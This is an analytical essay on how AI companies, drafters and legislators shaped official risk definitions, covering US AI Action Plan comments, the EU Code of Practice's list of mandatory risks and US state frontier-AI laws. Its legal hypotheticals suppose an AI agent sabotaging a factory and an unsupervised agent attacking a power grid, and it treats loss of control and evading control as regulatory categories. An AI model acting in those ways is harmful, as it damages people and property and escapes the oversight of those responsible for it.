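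The US government asked for comments on a national AI plan in February 2025 and later published more than 10,000 of them (Washington Technology, *National AI Action plan should expand open-source offerings, respondents say*, 2025). The government had already announced the direction it wanted. According to NITRD's page *Comments Received in Response to*, the request was meant to help define what would "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance". Companies used the same language. OpenAI (2025), for example, put a sentence from the president's executive order at the top of its submission.

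OpenAI proposed a "purely voluntary" partnership in which federal agencies would test models and share classified information about threats. The proposal listed the risks of cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; economic espionage; and back doors or "malign influence" in foreign models. It did not list discrimination, sexual deepfakes or loss of control. Elsewhere in the submission, OpenAI said that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek more readily help with identity fraud.

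OpenAI proposed that companies receive protection from liability in return for taking part, including protection from state rules on the security of frontier models. Its example of such a rule was SB 1047, the vetoed Californian bill on catastrophic harm. OpenAI was asking for relief from laws about the same dangers it wanted the government to study. This counts against the view that it stressed catastrophe to obtain binding rules, at least in 2025, but by the summer of 2026 it was asking for independent tests before release.

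Anthropic put more weight on government capacity. It asked federal agencies to build up their ability to test American and foreign models for national security risks, including the risk that models could help people develop biological weapons. It also asked for tighter export controls on advanced chips and for the government to track AI's effects on the economy, including harm to workers, which OpenAI's testing proposal left out.

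Google's best-known request was for the law to treat training on copyrighted works as fair use, and OpenAI agreed, according to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*. Just Security lists both companies among those that wanted federal law to override state AI laws. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* criticizes Meta and OpenAI for using DeepSeek's success to justify policies they had lobbied for before the Chinese company became known. It describes the companies' comments as long lists of risks they didn't want to be liable for and laws they didn't want to obey. In a way, those lists also concern how risk is defined, because a harm has little official standing if nobody is liable for it.

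The plan came out on 23 July 2025. It made an overall commitment to deregulation, which Georgetown Law notes the industry had lobbied for heavily, but it didn't mention fair use. The companies got part of what they wanted on state laws. The law firm Mintz (2025) found no mention of pre-emption in the plan, though it directed agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding some federal money. OpenAI had acknowledged in a footnote that overriding state law would take an act of Congress, so the plan could not have granted this request in full.

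The closest match is on testing. The plan assigned CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks and look for back doors and malign influence in models from rival countries. OpenAI had used almost the same words. But Anthropic had also asked for tests of foreign models, and worry about Chinese technology was common in Washington long before either company wrote. *President Trump’s AI Action Plan Misses the Mark*, a critical response from the consumer group Public Knowledge, credits experts' public comments for the plan's support for evaluation, research on how models work, and open models. Many kinds of respondents, including universities, had asked for open models, so Meta's agreement with the plan on that point is weak evidence of Meta's influence.

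The administration's plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its voluntary framework for managing AI risks. This change went beyond anything in OpenAI's proposals on regulation and followed from positions the administration already held. A researcher who knew only that the references had disappeared and that companies had often met officials could easily have blamed the companies.

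Nobody can code 10,000 comments by hand this closely, but researchers could adapt the automated method Tran and colleagues used to count cited sources, and sort requests by the harms they would add or remove. They would still need the drafts that companies were asking the government to change, because without them they couldn't tell whether a company had influenced the government or simply agreed with it.

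## How the EU's list of mandatory AI risks was negotiated

The European Commission published four versions of the list of risks that signatories to the EU's Code of Practice must assess, the first in November 2024 and the last in July 2025. Two campaign groups have seen confidential papers in which Google and Microsoft asked for a change to the list. Few other cases allow such a close check on whether an official risk definition moved towards what companies wanted.

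### Who wrote the Code and who could comment

The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The Act defines these risks in one sentence, which is too general to serve as a checklist, so it leaves the types of risk to be identified in the Code. Kroet, in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, reports that the Commission appointed thirteen experts, who began drafting in September 2024, and that about 1,000 participants could give feedback. The AI Office chose the experts for their knowledge and their independence, which included having no financial interests.

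Nine of the thirteen drafters led the work on the safety and security chapter, which contains the risk list. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake, and Markus Anderljung, who had led the 2023 paper *Frontier AI Regulation*. That paper's first example of a danger was biological and chemical weapons. At least one drafter had therefore treated these weapons as a leading concern before any company could lobby over the Code, although some of his co-authors worked for AI companies.

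The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports 427 submissions to the opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. Participants could comment on the third draft until 30 March 2025. The chairs then wrote the final version without publishing another draft, so the last round of changes is the hardest to trace.

Providers could also talk to the chairs directly. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, describes workshops for the companies that the Code would regulate. Nearly half of the organisations on the reported invitation list were American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic.

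About 350 other organisations were limited to working group meetings and crowded plenary sessions. They submitted questions beforehand and voted on which ones the AI Office should answer. During the meetings they could react with emojis but could not write comments or unmute themselves. Insiders told the investigators that participants never received the minutes of the provider workshops, despite a commitment to share them. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, which campaigns for free expression, said the organisers told them to expect only minor changes at that stage.

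In a private meeting in January 2025, Google complained to the Commission that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers. The other stakeholders did include far more organisations, but a small group can discuss a draft with its authors, which hundreds of people on a muted video call cannot do.

Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Kroet that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had used the same channels. This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own announcement of the third draft, which offered dedicated workshops to model providers and member states. It also mentioned plans for extra workshops with civil society and with companies that build on the models. Providers clearly had better access, but we cannot tell from that alone what they achieved with it.

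### Four versions of the list

The table compares the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) with the three versions that followed. Every signatory had to treat "mandatory" risks as systemic and could add "optional" ones. For "must consider" risks, signatories had to ask whether their model posed the risk at a systemic level. They had to assess "conditional" risks only if they could reasonably foresee them and the risks were specific to the model's high-impact capabilities.

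| Risk | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | Final, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Cyber offence | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Loss of control | Mandatory | Mandatory, as "loss of human oversight" | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Automated AI research | Mandatory, as a separate risk | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
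| Manipulation | Mandatory, including disinformation | Mandatory, including election interference | Mandatory, limited to behaviour | Mandatory, covering behaviour and beliefs |
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Mandatory | Mandatory | Conditional | Must consider |
| Privacy violations | Optional | Must consider | Conditional | Must consider |
| Child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | Open question | Must consider | Conditional | Must consider |
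| Environmental harm | Optional | Must consider | Conditional | Must consider |

The number of mandatory risks fell from six to five and then to four, but discrimination was the only risk the drafters removed from the mandatory list altogether. In December, they moved automated AI research under loss of human oversight, so it was no longer a separate entry.

The entry on manipulation also changed. In November it covered disinformation, loss of trust in the media and the "oversimplification of knowledge". By March it covered the targeted distortion of people's behaviour, included large-scale fraud as an example, and no longer mentioned elections or democratic values. False content and threats to democratic processes had moved to the conditional list. The final Code again mentioned people's beliefs and the danger to democratic processes, but no longer named fraud.

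### The request to make discrimination optional

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, dated 19 December 2024, described discrimination as a risk that a single model could pass on to many products. For example, if a model rates job applicants with foreign names lower, every recruitment tool built on it may do the same. The entry left out deliberate misuse of a model and protected lawful expression.

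Google and Microsoft responded to this draft in papers submitted to member states. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl saw the papers and report that both companies used identical words to ask for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to become an optional risk. The investigators conclude that the two supposed competitors had coordinated their positions on minute details of the Code. The companies might instead have copied the wording from a trade association, which would also be a form of coordination.

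The March draft no longer listed discrimination as a mandatory risk. The investigators write that the companies "got their way", which is true of the draft's wording, but they don't show how the companies' request reached the chairs. The chairs met with member states' representatives, who could have passed it on, and both companies were on the list for the provider workshops, where they could have made the request themselves. The investigation includes no minutes or messages that document either route.

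The November draft already separated mandatory risks from a weaker tier, although the investigators also believe that the December draft introduced this split and so gave companies something to lobby over. Under the November draft, signatories "may identify further systemic risks", and the examples included privacy and the environment. The December draft strengthened this lower tier by requiring signatories to commit to considering the risks in it. Google and Microsoft were therefore asking the drafters to move discrimination into an existing category.

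### The chairs' reasons and the replies

The chairs explained in notes to the March draft that they had "sharpened" the list to focus on risks specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. They emphasised that the removed risks were serious, but found that they were better handled under other parts of the AI Act or other laws, including the EU's rules on data protection and online platforms.

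The chairs gave a third reason in an explanatory document on their website. They wanted to make compliance "as easy as possible" by building on the kind of safety framework many companies already used, according to 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning*, a joint letter from children's rights, digital rights and research organisations that quotes the document.

The dispute over high-impact capabilities is about what "specific" means in the Act's definition of systemic risk. Older models can already sort job applications unfairly, while detailed help with a biological weapon might come only from a model near the frontier. If "specific" means that a risk arises only from high-impact capabilities, the chairs were applying the law as written.

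*Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the digital rights group CDT, cites research suggesting that making models larger can worsen their prejudice against speakers of an American dialect, even as the models get better at understanding it. If so, some discrimination grows with capability, and a provider could not dismiss the whole category as a problem of weak models.

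The joint letter instead points out that, under Article 51, a model can fall under the systemic risk rules because of its impact as well as its capabilities. This does not fully answer the chairs, because Article 51 determines which models the rules cover, not which risks providers must look for. The definition determines those risks, and it names fundamental rights among the interests it protects. That makes it hard to argue that risks to rights can never be systemic, but it does not prove that discrimination is always a systemic risk.

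The argument that other laws already cover a risk is weaker. Computer crime and biological weapons are illegal too, and nobody proposed removing them from the list for that reason. Another law makes a listing unnecessary only if it requires the model's developer to look for the harm. Suppose a hundred firms build loan-screening tools on one model that underrates applicants from certain districts. The AI Act's high-risk rules would make each firm check its own tool, but none of them could retrain the model, and they might all have to discover separately a fault that the developer could correct once. But the developer may not know how a bank in Spain uses the model, while the firm that built the tool can test it on realistic Spanish applications. Testing at both levels therefore makes sense, and the joint letter argues that the Act requires providers to assess systemic risks whether or not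 anyone else must.

The reason about company frameworks is the closest to an admission of industry influence. If drafters choose risks partly because companies already test for them, companies affect the official list before they lobby. The letter replied that only one of the company frameworks the chairs cited set out to meaningfully address human rights and child sexual abuse material. A regulator who wants rules to work quickly has a reason to start with existing tests, but the harms that companies have ignored are then least likely to make the list.

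### The lawmakers' objection

Some of the politicians who had negotiated the AI Act also protested. In a *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), they told Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, that making these risks voluntary "was never the intention of the trilogue agreement". A trilogue is a negotiation between the Parliament, the Council and the Commission. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators, was the first to sign. Eunews (2025) also names Carme Artigas, who had led the talks for the Council. According to ANSA (2025), the signatories accused the drafters of "completely reinterpreting and narrowing a legal text" through a code of practice.

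The signatories were well placed to know what the negotiators had meant. But a letter written a year after the Parliament voted cannot change the law's wording, and the negotiators had agreed to the word "specific".

They also exaggerated when they said the March draft made assessing these risks "entirely voluntary". The draft required signatories to assess any other systemic risk that they could reasonably foresee from their model and that was specific to high-impact capabilities. Van der Geest criticized the draft more precisely, asking what "foreseeable" meant and saying she expected providers to decide for themselves. A company that had never tested for discrimination could say in good faith that it had not foreseen that risk.

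The joint letter also pointed out that, after the change, outside assessors would examine only the risks a provider had selected, so if the provider left out discrimination, the independent assessment would leave it out too.

### What the final Code requires

Zacherl (2025), in *Code of Practice*, reproduces the final text of 10 July 2025. Alexander Zacherl was one of the vice-chairs. The text specifies four systemic risks that every signatory must assess:

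- **CBRN weapons:** a model enables chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents, for instance by making it much easier to design or obtain such weapons.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** a model enables the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions.

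Signatories must also search for other systemic risks. They first list risks that could stem from the model, based on five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They must draw on a set of examples that includes non-discrimination, privacy, the environment, democratic processes, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images, and take into account reports of serious incidents and relevant information from the AI Office. They then analyse the nature and sources of each risk and identify which are systemic.

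ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) likewise describes compiling this list as an obligation for signatories. This is a change from the March draft, in which the duty to look at other risks began only once a signatory could reasonably foresee them. The final text also added public mental health and the concentration of power to the examples, and "capabilities that could cause the persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" to the possible sources of risk.

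However, each risk on the list must meet the Act's definition of systemic risk, including the condition that it be specific to high-impact capabilities. Suppose a provider releases a model that employers will use to rank job applicants. The provider puts discrimination on its first list. If it then finds that older models rank applicants just as unfairly, it can conclude that the risk is not systemic and assess it no further. If it finds that the new model can guess an applicant's ethnicity from subtle features of their writing, which older models could not do, the risk may count as systemic. The provider would then have to develop scenarios of how the harm could happen, test the model for it, and decide whether the risk is acceptable.

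A signatory can't use this filter to avoid the four specified risks. For each of those, it must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. For any other systemic risk, it can use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. Discrimination is therefore back in the Code as something every signatory must consider. Whether anybody tests for it depends on the provider's own analysis, which the AI Office can question.

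According to Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice*, Benifei and another member of the Parliament, Michael McNamara, welcomed the final Code as a compromise that gave a first level of protection, but they worried about its implementation.

### Other requests, granted and refused

The request on discrimination was partly successful in the end. Companies were more clearly successful with some of the copyright rules. Earlier drafts would have required signatories to carry out "copyright due diligence" on datasets obtained from others. Google and Microsoft objected that the copyright measures would reverse the burden of proof, and the March draft required only reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information.

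Corporate Europe Observatory overstates another of its copyright examples. It writes that a ban on copyright-infringing uses of a model became a duty to make reasonable efforts against infringing output, but the March draft contained both. Signatories still had to prohibit infringing uses in their terms and conditions, except for models under a free and open-source licence. The final Code then strengthened the rule on output by requiring technical safeguards instead of reasonable efforts.

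Companies mostly failed to get rid of outside testing. A representative of an AI governance nonprofit told the investigators that the industry had pushed back against external evaluation. The final Code still requires providers to have independent external evaluators test their models for systemic risks. A provider can go without them if its model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already passed an assessment, or if the provider searches early and finds nobody qualified. The second exception could matter a great deal in a field with few qualified evaluators.

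Hugging Face, which hosts AI models that anyone can download, was also on the list for the provider workshops. Its comments on the first draft, *EU AI Act*, recommended completely reconsidering the approach to systemic risk, a request that would have pleased many of the industry's critics but also failed. Hugging Face warned that so much effort on the listed categories would leave too little for risks "more grounded in recent evidence". It repeated its concerns about the selected risks after the third draft, but all four stayed on the mandatory list. The companies disagreed about which dangers should count, as Google and Microsoft wanted fewer present harms on that list, while Hugging Face wanted more attention to them.

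The chairs also made changes that suited providers, and did not say who had asked for them. The December draft had signatories define their risk tiers on a scale that was "fixed and comparable" between companies. The chairs dropped this in March because it contradicted the freedom they had given signatories to define tiers in different ways. As a result, two companies can both comply with the Code while setting different levels at which the same skill in virology becomes unacceptable.

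Under the December draft, signatories also had to publish their safety frameworks and reports on their models, with sensitive parts removed. The final Code requires only summaries, and only where necessary. If a provider decides that discrimination is not a systemic risk of its model, outsiders may never see the analysis behind that decision.

### The consultants who supported the drafting

To support the AI Office while the experts wrote the Code, the Commission hired a consortium of two consultancies, Wavestone and Intellera, and a think tank, the Centre for European Policy Studies. All three had ties to companies that the Code would regulate. Microsoft had selected Wavestone in 2023 to help French companies adopt its AI assistant, and gave it a partner award at the end of 2024, when Wavestone was already working on the Code. Accenture, which describes itself as a key partner of Amazon,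 Google and Microsoft, had bought Intellera in April 2024. The think tank's corporate members, which pay between €15,000 and €30,000 a year, included Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

According to insiders, the consultants prepared meetings, managed communication with participants, and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. Summarising is the most sensitive of these tasks. If a summary covers 40 submissions defending the discrimination entry in one line, the chairs may underestimate support for the entry. The investigators found no evidence that the consultants distorted anything.

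EU financial rules require the Commission to reject a contractor whose conflicting interests could affect its impartiality. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the investigators consulted, said that the Commission has wide discretion in such cases and that ties to a company do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest. He considered the arrangement legal but possibly problematic from a democratic point of view, and wanted to know whether the consortium had declared its ties. The Commission did not answer the investigators' questions before publication. Wavestone would not say which tasks the consortium had carried out, and the other two organisations did not respond.

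### Why the list changed

The companies asked for the change before it appeared in the March draft, but it could also have other causes. The chairs gave a legal reason for it, and some evidence supports their explanation. In a note it added to the December draft, the AI Office wrote that systemic risk had to mean the same thing for all providers, including those that never sign the Code, so parts of the list might fit better in its own guidelines. The AI Office therefore had doubts about how the list related to the law before Google and Microsoft wrote their papers on that draft.

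The legal explanation is incomplete, though. The December draft listed the considerations its drafters had used to choose the five mandatory risks, and the first was that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. Discrimination met this condition in December but not in March, although the Act had not changed in between. The chairs may have applied the condition more carefully the second time, or somebody may have persuaded them to read it more narrowly. They did not record the reason in their notes.

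The December draft also considered whether providers, scientists or others had already shown that aspects of a risk could be assessed, which favoured harms that had already been researched. The chairs removed this consideration from the March draft along with the other practical ones. While it applied, companies could have influenced the list by choosing what to study. But discrimination was on the list at that time, so this consideration can't explain why discrimination was removed.

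Pressure from the US government may also have helped weaken the Code. In February 2025, at a summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance warned that European regulation could "kill" AI, and the administration threatened tariffs in response to European fines and taxes on technology companies. Benifei told Fortune (2025) that the political climate might have contributed to the weakening of the Code. The Commission later confirmed that the US Mission to the EU had sent a letter opposing the Code. News of the letter came at the end of April, at least a month after the March draft, so the letter is more likely to have affected the final text. But the final text gave fundamental rights more weight than the March draft had, so if the letter was meant to shorten the list, it didn't succeed.

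The Commission was also changing its own priorities. A week after Meta and Google criticised the Code, Virkkunen promised at the Paris summit that it would not create "any extra burden". Officials who wanted less regulation for economic reasons could have welcomed a shorter list even if no company had mentioned discrimination.

The chairs also needed companies to sign the Code, which is voluntary. Meta's chief lobbyist had said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google had cast doubt on its participation. A civil society representative told the investigators that without the companies' signatures the Code would be "a joke". The joint letter also expressed concern that the chairs were under huge pressure to reduce the Code's demands and attract as many signatories as possible.

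This pressure could work even on people who disagreed with the companies about everything. Suppose three out of ten providers would sign a code with five mandatory risks, and nine would sign a code with four. The chairs might choose four because they expect that code to protect the public better, even if they think the fifth risk is just as serious. The companies' ability to refuse to sign would then have changed the official list without changing anyone's mind about discrimination. This would not be epistemic capture, since the drafters would know what they were giving up. In their statement on the final Code, the chairs wrote that the work had involved "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints", which is consistent with both the bargaining and the legal explanations.

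Civil society groups could also leave the process, but with less effect. Reporters Without Borders left, while others stayed. A representative of one group that stayed said that their presence helped to legitimise the Code, but that the minimum requirements might fall even lower without them.

The same draft that downgraded discrimination also removed the references to elections and democratic values from the entry on manipulation. The investigators report no company request for the change to manipulation, which suggests that the lobbying papers are not the whole explanation. A general cause, such as a narrower reading of the law or a wish for a lighter Code, would explain both changes. However, companies may have asked for the narrower wording in a workshop whose minutes nobody else received.

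On this evidence, Google and Microsoft probably contributed to the change on discrimination, but the chairs might have made it anyway. The 336 submissions on the December draft could help answer this by showing whether anyone besides providers asked for discrimination to become an optional risk.

The partial reversal between March and July followed public protests from the lawmakers who had negotiated the Act and from civil society groups, and it moved the text in the direction they wanted. As with the companies, the order of events does not prove that the protests caused the change. But anyone who infers company influence from the March draft should also infer that the critics influenced the final one.

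### Meta's refusal to sign

Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral agreed to sign the final Code, but Meta refused. Meta had called the December draft "regulatory overreach" and said publicly that the Code's requirements went beyond the AI Act. After that draft, the chairs shortened the mandatory list, softened some of the copyright rules and dropped the common scale for risk tiers. If they made these concessions partly to win over Meta, this did not succeed. Google and Microsoft had asked for the change on discrimination, but nobody outside the companies can tell whether they would have refused to sign a Code with five mandatory risks.

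Although Meta refused to sign, the Act still requires it to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and to show in some other way that it does so. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Act as relatively vague about how providers should meet these duties. The AI Office therefore has to judge Meta's decision about which risks its models pose against a one-sentence definition, without a commitment from Meta to assess even the four risks that every signatory has accepted.

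## How US laws came to define catastrophe by deaths and damages

American bills and laws on frontier AI mostly define risk by how many people a model would have to kill or injure, or how much damage it would have to cause, and then list the kinds of event that count. California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

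The death and damage thresholds have moved both up and down since 2024, but the consequences of crossing them have changed more. California's first bill would have kept a dangerous model off the market. The laws that states later enacted mainly require companies to publish how they deal with danger. In October 2026, Politico revealed that Anthropic had offered Congress a draft bill that used the thresholds from California's disclosure law to set when the government could stop a model.

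### SB 1047 and the power to keep a model off the market

An early version of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, based its requirements on whether a model had a "hazardous capability". According to a California Senate analysis, a model had this capability if someone could use it to cause certain harms that would be much harder to cause without it. One was mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. The others were at least $500 million in damage, either from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from a model autonomously doing something that would be a crime if a person did it.

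The version the legislature passed used the term "critical harm". It added mass casualties to the cyberattack and autonomous crime categories, and a fourth category covered other grave harms of comparable severity. The bill set no number of deaths for "mass casualties". The definition affected whether a company could sell its product. According to ASIS's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*, a developer could not use a covered model commercially or publicly if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or enable a critical harm.

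Most of the largest companies opposed the bill. In an August 2024 letter, OpenAI argued that rules on frontier safety should be left to the federal government, an objection that would apply to any state's definition of catastrophe. Anthropic instead asked for amendments. In a letter quoted in the forum comment *What’s the evidence that this document is real / written by Anthropic?*, it proposed "focusing on deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement", meaning that the state would hold companies responsible for actual catastrophes but would not tell them beforehand how to prevent one.

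That would let developers change their safeguards as they learned more. But no developer could pay for the largest catastrophes, so the threat of a lawsuit is least effective against the harms the bill was meant to prevent. The legislature adopted part of this approach. It limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm had happened, but kept the ban on models that posed an unreasonable risk.

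Amodei described these negotiations in a post on 7 December 2026, which 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”* (2026) published in full in Chinese. He had concluded that the governor would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one large AI company was neutral, but all of them hated it. He wrote most of Anthropic's letter and tried to soften the other companies' opposition, but they decided that even the amended bill was too strict. One investor, he recalls, made extreme threats to get Anthropic to oppose the bill outright. Anthropic eventually sent a letter of cautious support, and Amodei phoned the governor. He was defending his company's record in the post, so his account is weak evidence of what the other companies wanted.

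Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected mainly that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous, and that it ignored where people would use the models. He did not object to the $500 million damage threshold.

### How SB 53 changed the figures

Newsom asked a group of experts, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to advise on what to do next. According to Johnson's *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*, their June 2025 report called for transparency and whistleblower protections. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* describes SB 53 as an attempt to put the group's recommendations into law.

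In the summer of 2025, SB 53 defined a catastrophic risk as one of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, according to a California Assembly analysis. This doubled the damage figure in SB 1047 and set a number for casualties for the first time. By September, the casualty threshold had fallen to 50. A lower threshold brings more risks under the law, so a company that wanted a narrow definition is unlikely to have requested this change.

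Most of the other late changes made the bill lighter. A September analysis by the California Assembly (2025) lists them:

- The maximum civil penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- Contractors lost the bill's whistleblower protections.
- Companies no longer had to publish risk assessments of models they used only internally, but had to send confidential summaries to the state's emergency office.
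- Some kinds of critical safety incident now counted only if they had actually caused harm.

The same round of amendments excluded from the definition falls in share value, lawful activity by the federal government, and risks from information that is publicly available in much the same form. Suppose an AI agent sabotages a factory, destroying $300 million of equipment and reducing the owner's market value by $5 billion. Only the $300 million would count, so the sabotage would not meet the law's definition of a catastrophe.

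Three advocacy organisations, Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, sponsored SB 53. According to Amodei's post, Anthropic had earlier written a stronger draft that fed into the bill, but the bill's author had to compromise until at least one other large AI company was neutral. That would explain the lower penalty and narrower reporting, though Amodei doesn't say which changes the other company wanted. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote to Newsom asking California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a testing agreement with the federal government. California would then, in effect, have accepted other authorities' lists of risks in place of its own.

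Anthropic endorsed SB 53, saying the law would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and many other frontier companies already followed. The law sets no standard for those practices. According to the California Legislature's analysis, a developer has to explain whether and how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. A company with weak safeguards therefore complies if it describes them truthfully and follows its own framework. For the smallest company that has to publish a framework, the maximum penalty for a violation is only 0.2% of annual revenue.

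### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage. Like SB 1047, it barred large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of such harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that replaced most of the text with California's wording, lowered the casualty threshold to California's figure, and dropped the ban on release.

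When New York widened the definition, it also removed the duty that made the definition most burdensome for companies. Comparing only the casualty figures would therefore give the false impression that the law had become stricter. Both developers and advocates who feared a veto could welcome the combined change.

In Illinois, companies argued mainly over developers' liability for catastrophes. OpenAI backed a bill in 2026 that would have limited it. Anthropic opposed that bill as a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", Fortune (2026) reports, and supported another, SB 3261, which defined catastrophic risk as an incident that could kill or seriously injure 50 or more people. SB 3261 separately required developers to publish a child protection plan, so chatbots' effects on children did not have to count as a catastrophe to be covered.

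Illinois eventually enacted SB 315, which Amodei calls the strongest law in the country. He believes Anthropic played a key part in it. He also says SB 53 made it possible to advance stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts.

### Three harms under each definition

The table sets out the main definitions, with Anthropic's draft of October 2026 for comparison.

| Text | Casualties | Damage | Causes that count | Main exclusions |
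|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | "Mass casualties", with no number | At least $500 million | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; autonomous crimes; other harms of comparable gravity | Information reasonably available to the public |
| SB 53, as enacted in 2025 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion | Expert-level help with CBRN weapons; cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight; evading control | Similar public information; loss of share value; lawful federal activity |
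| RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries | At least $1 billion | CBRN weapons; autonomous crimes | Most harm by other people that the developer could not have foreseen or prevented |
| RAISE Act, as amended | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 |
| Anthropic's draft, 2026 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion | Biological weapons; evading control; cyberattack | Risks that are not imminent |

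Suppose an unsupervised AI agent attacks an electricity company and causes a blackout. Nobody is hurt, but the damage comes to $800 million. This would be a critical harm under SB 1047, which set the threshold at $500 million. The damage would be too low to qualify under any later text, although most of them list cyberattack as a cause. If the blackout had seriously injured 51 hospital patients, it would have qualified in California regardless of the financial damage.

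Suppose investigators link a chatbot to 60 suicides over two years. SB 53 requires a single incident, and 60 deaths after separate conversations are hard to describe as one. The law also limits which causes count, and the chatbot did not help with a weapon, commit a cyberattack or escape anyone's control. A prosecutor might argue that its messages were a crime, but would still have to treat the deaths as one event. The RAISE Act as first passed didn't require a single incident, but 60 deaths would have been too few. They would have had the best chance of qualifying under SB 1047, which also covered comparably grave harms, though a court would probably have read that category in light of the weapons and attacks listed before it.

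In the third case, employers across the country use a model that underrates applicants from certain ethnic groups. It wrongly rejects 200,000 people, who lose $2 billion in wages. That is twice SB 53's damage figure, but the harm doesn't count as catastrophic because discrimination is not among the law's listed causes and lost wages are not obviously damage to property. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes SB 53 as focused on catastrophic risk "rather than more immediate risks such as bias, misinformation, or privacy concerns".

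| Harm | SB 1047 | SB 53 and amended RAISE | RAISE as first passed | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack costing $800 million | Counts | Does not count | Does not count | Does not count |
| Chatbot linked to 60 suicides | Probably does not count | Does not count | Does not count | Does not count |
| Biased hiring costing $2 billion in wages | Does not count | Does not count | Does not count | Does not count |

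Changing the death and damage thresholds could bring the cyberattack under the definition, but not the biased hiring. To cover the suicides, legislators would have to change both the list of causes and the single-incident rule. Judging whether companies have narrowed an American definition therefore requires looking at the causes as well as the thresholds, and the causes have changed less. The early SB 1047 already listed weapons and autonomous crime or cyberattack. Most large companies opposed that bill, so they are unlikely to have dictated the list.

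### Federal plans to stop a model

Two proposals in June 2026 revived the idea of stopping a model, this time at the federal level. The first was a bipartisan discussion draft in the House of Representatives. It was presented as "one national standard" to replace dozens of legal regimes, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Broadband Breakfast reports that the draft would have blocked states from regulating AI development for three years. It would also have given CAISI, the government's testing institute, a basis in law and $100 million a year, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced a version in July as the FRONTIER Act, which would let the government stop the deployment of risky models.

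Anthropic published the second, its Advanced AI Framework, on 10 June. The framework covered models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but only if the developer earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development (Quartz, 2026). It would let governments block models that posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" and impose fines that rose with a company's worldwide revenue and with repeated violations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Reporters immediately expected people to accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance.

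Anthropic was more cautious about this power in private talks. Three senators from both parties were close to proposing a bill on advanced AI when disagreements with the company put it on hold, according to a report by the news outlet Punchbowl, summarised in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*. Anthropic wanted the bill to require developers to disclose risks publicly, which would have made it stricter. The company also objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to obtain injunctions. If the report is right, one company's objections were enough to delay a bill that the Senate majority leader was negotiating.

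### Anthropic's confidential draft

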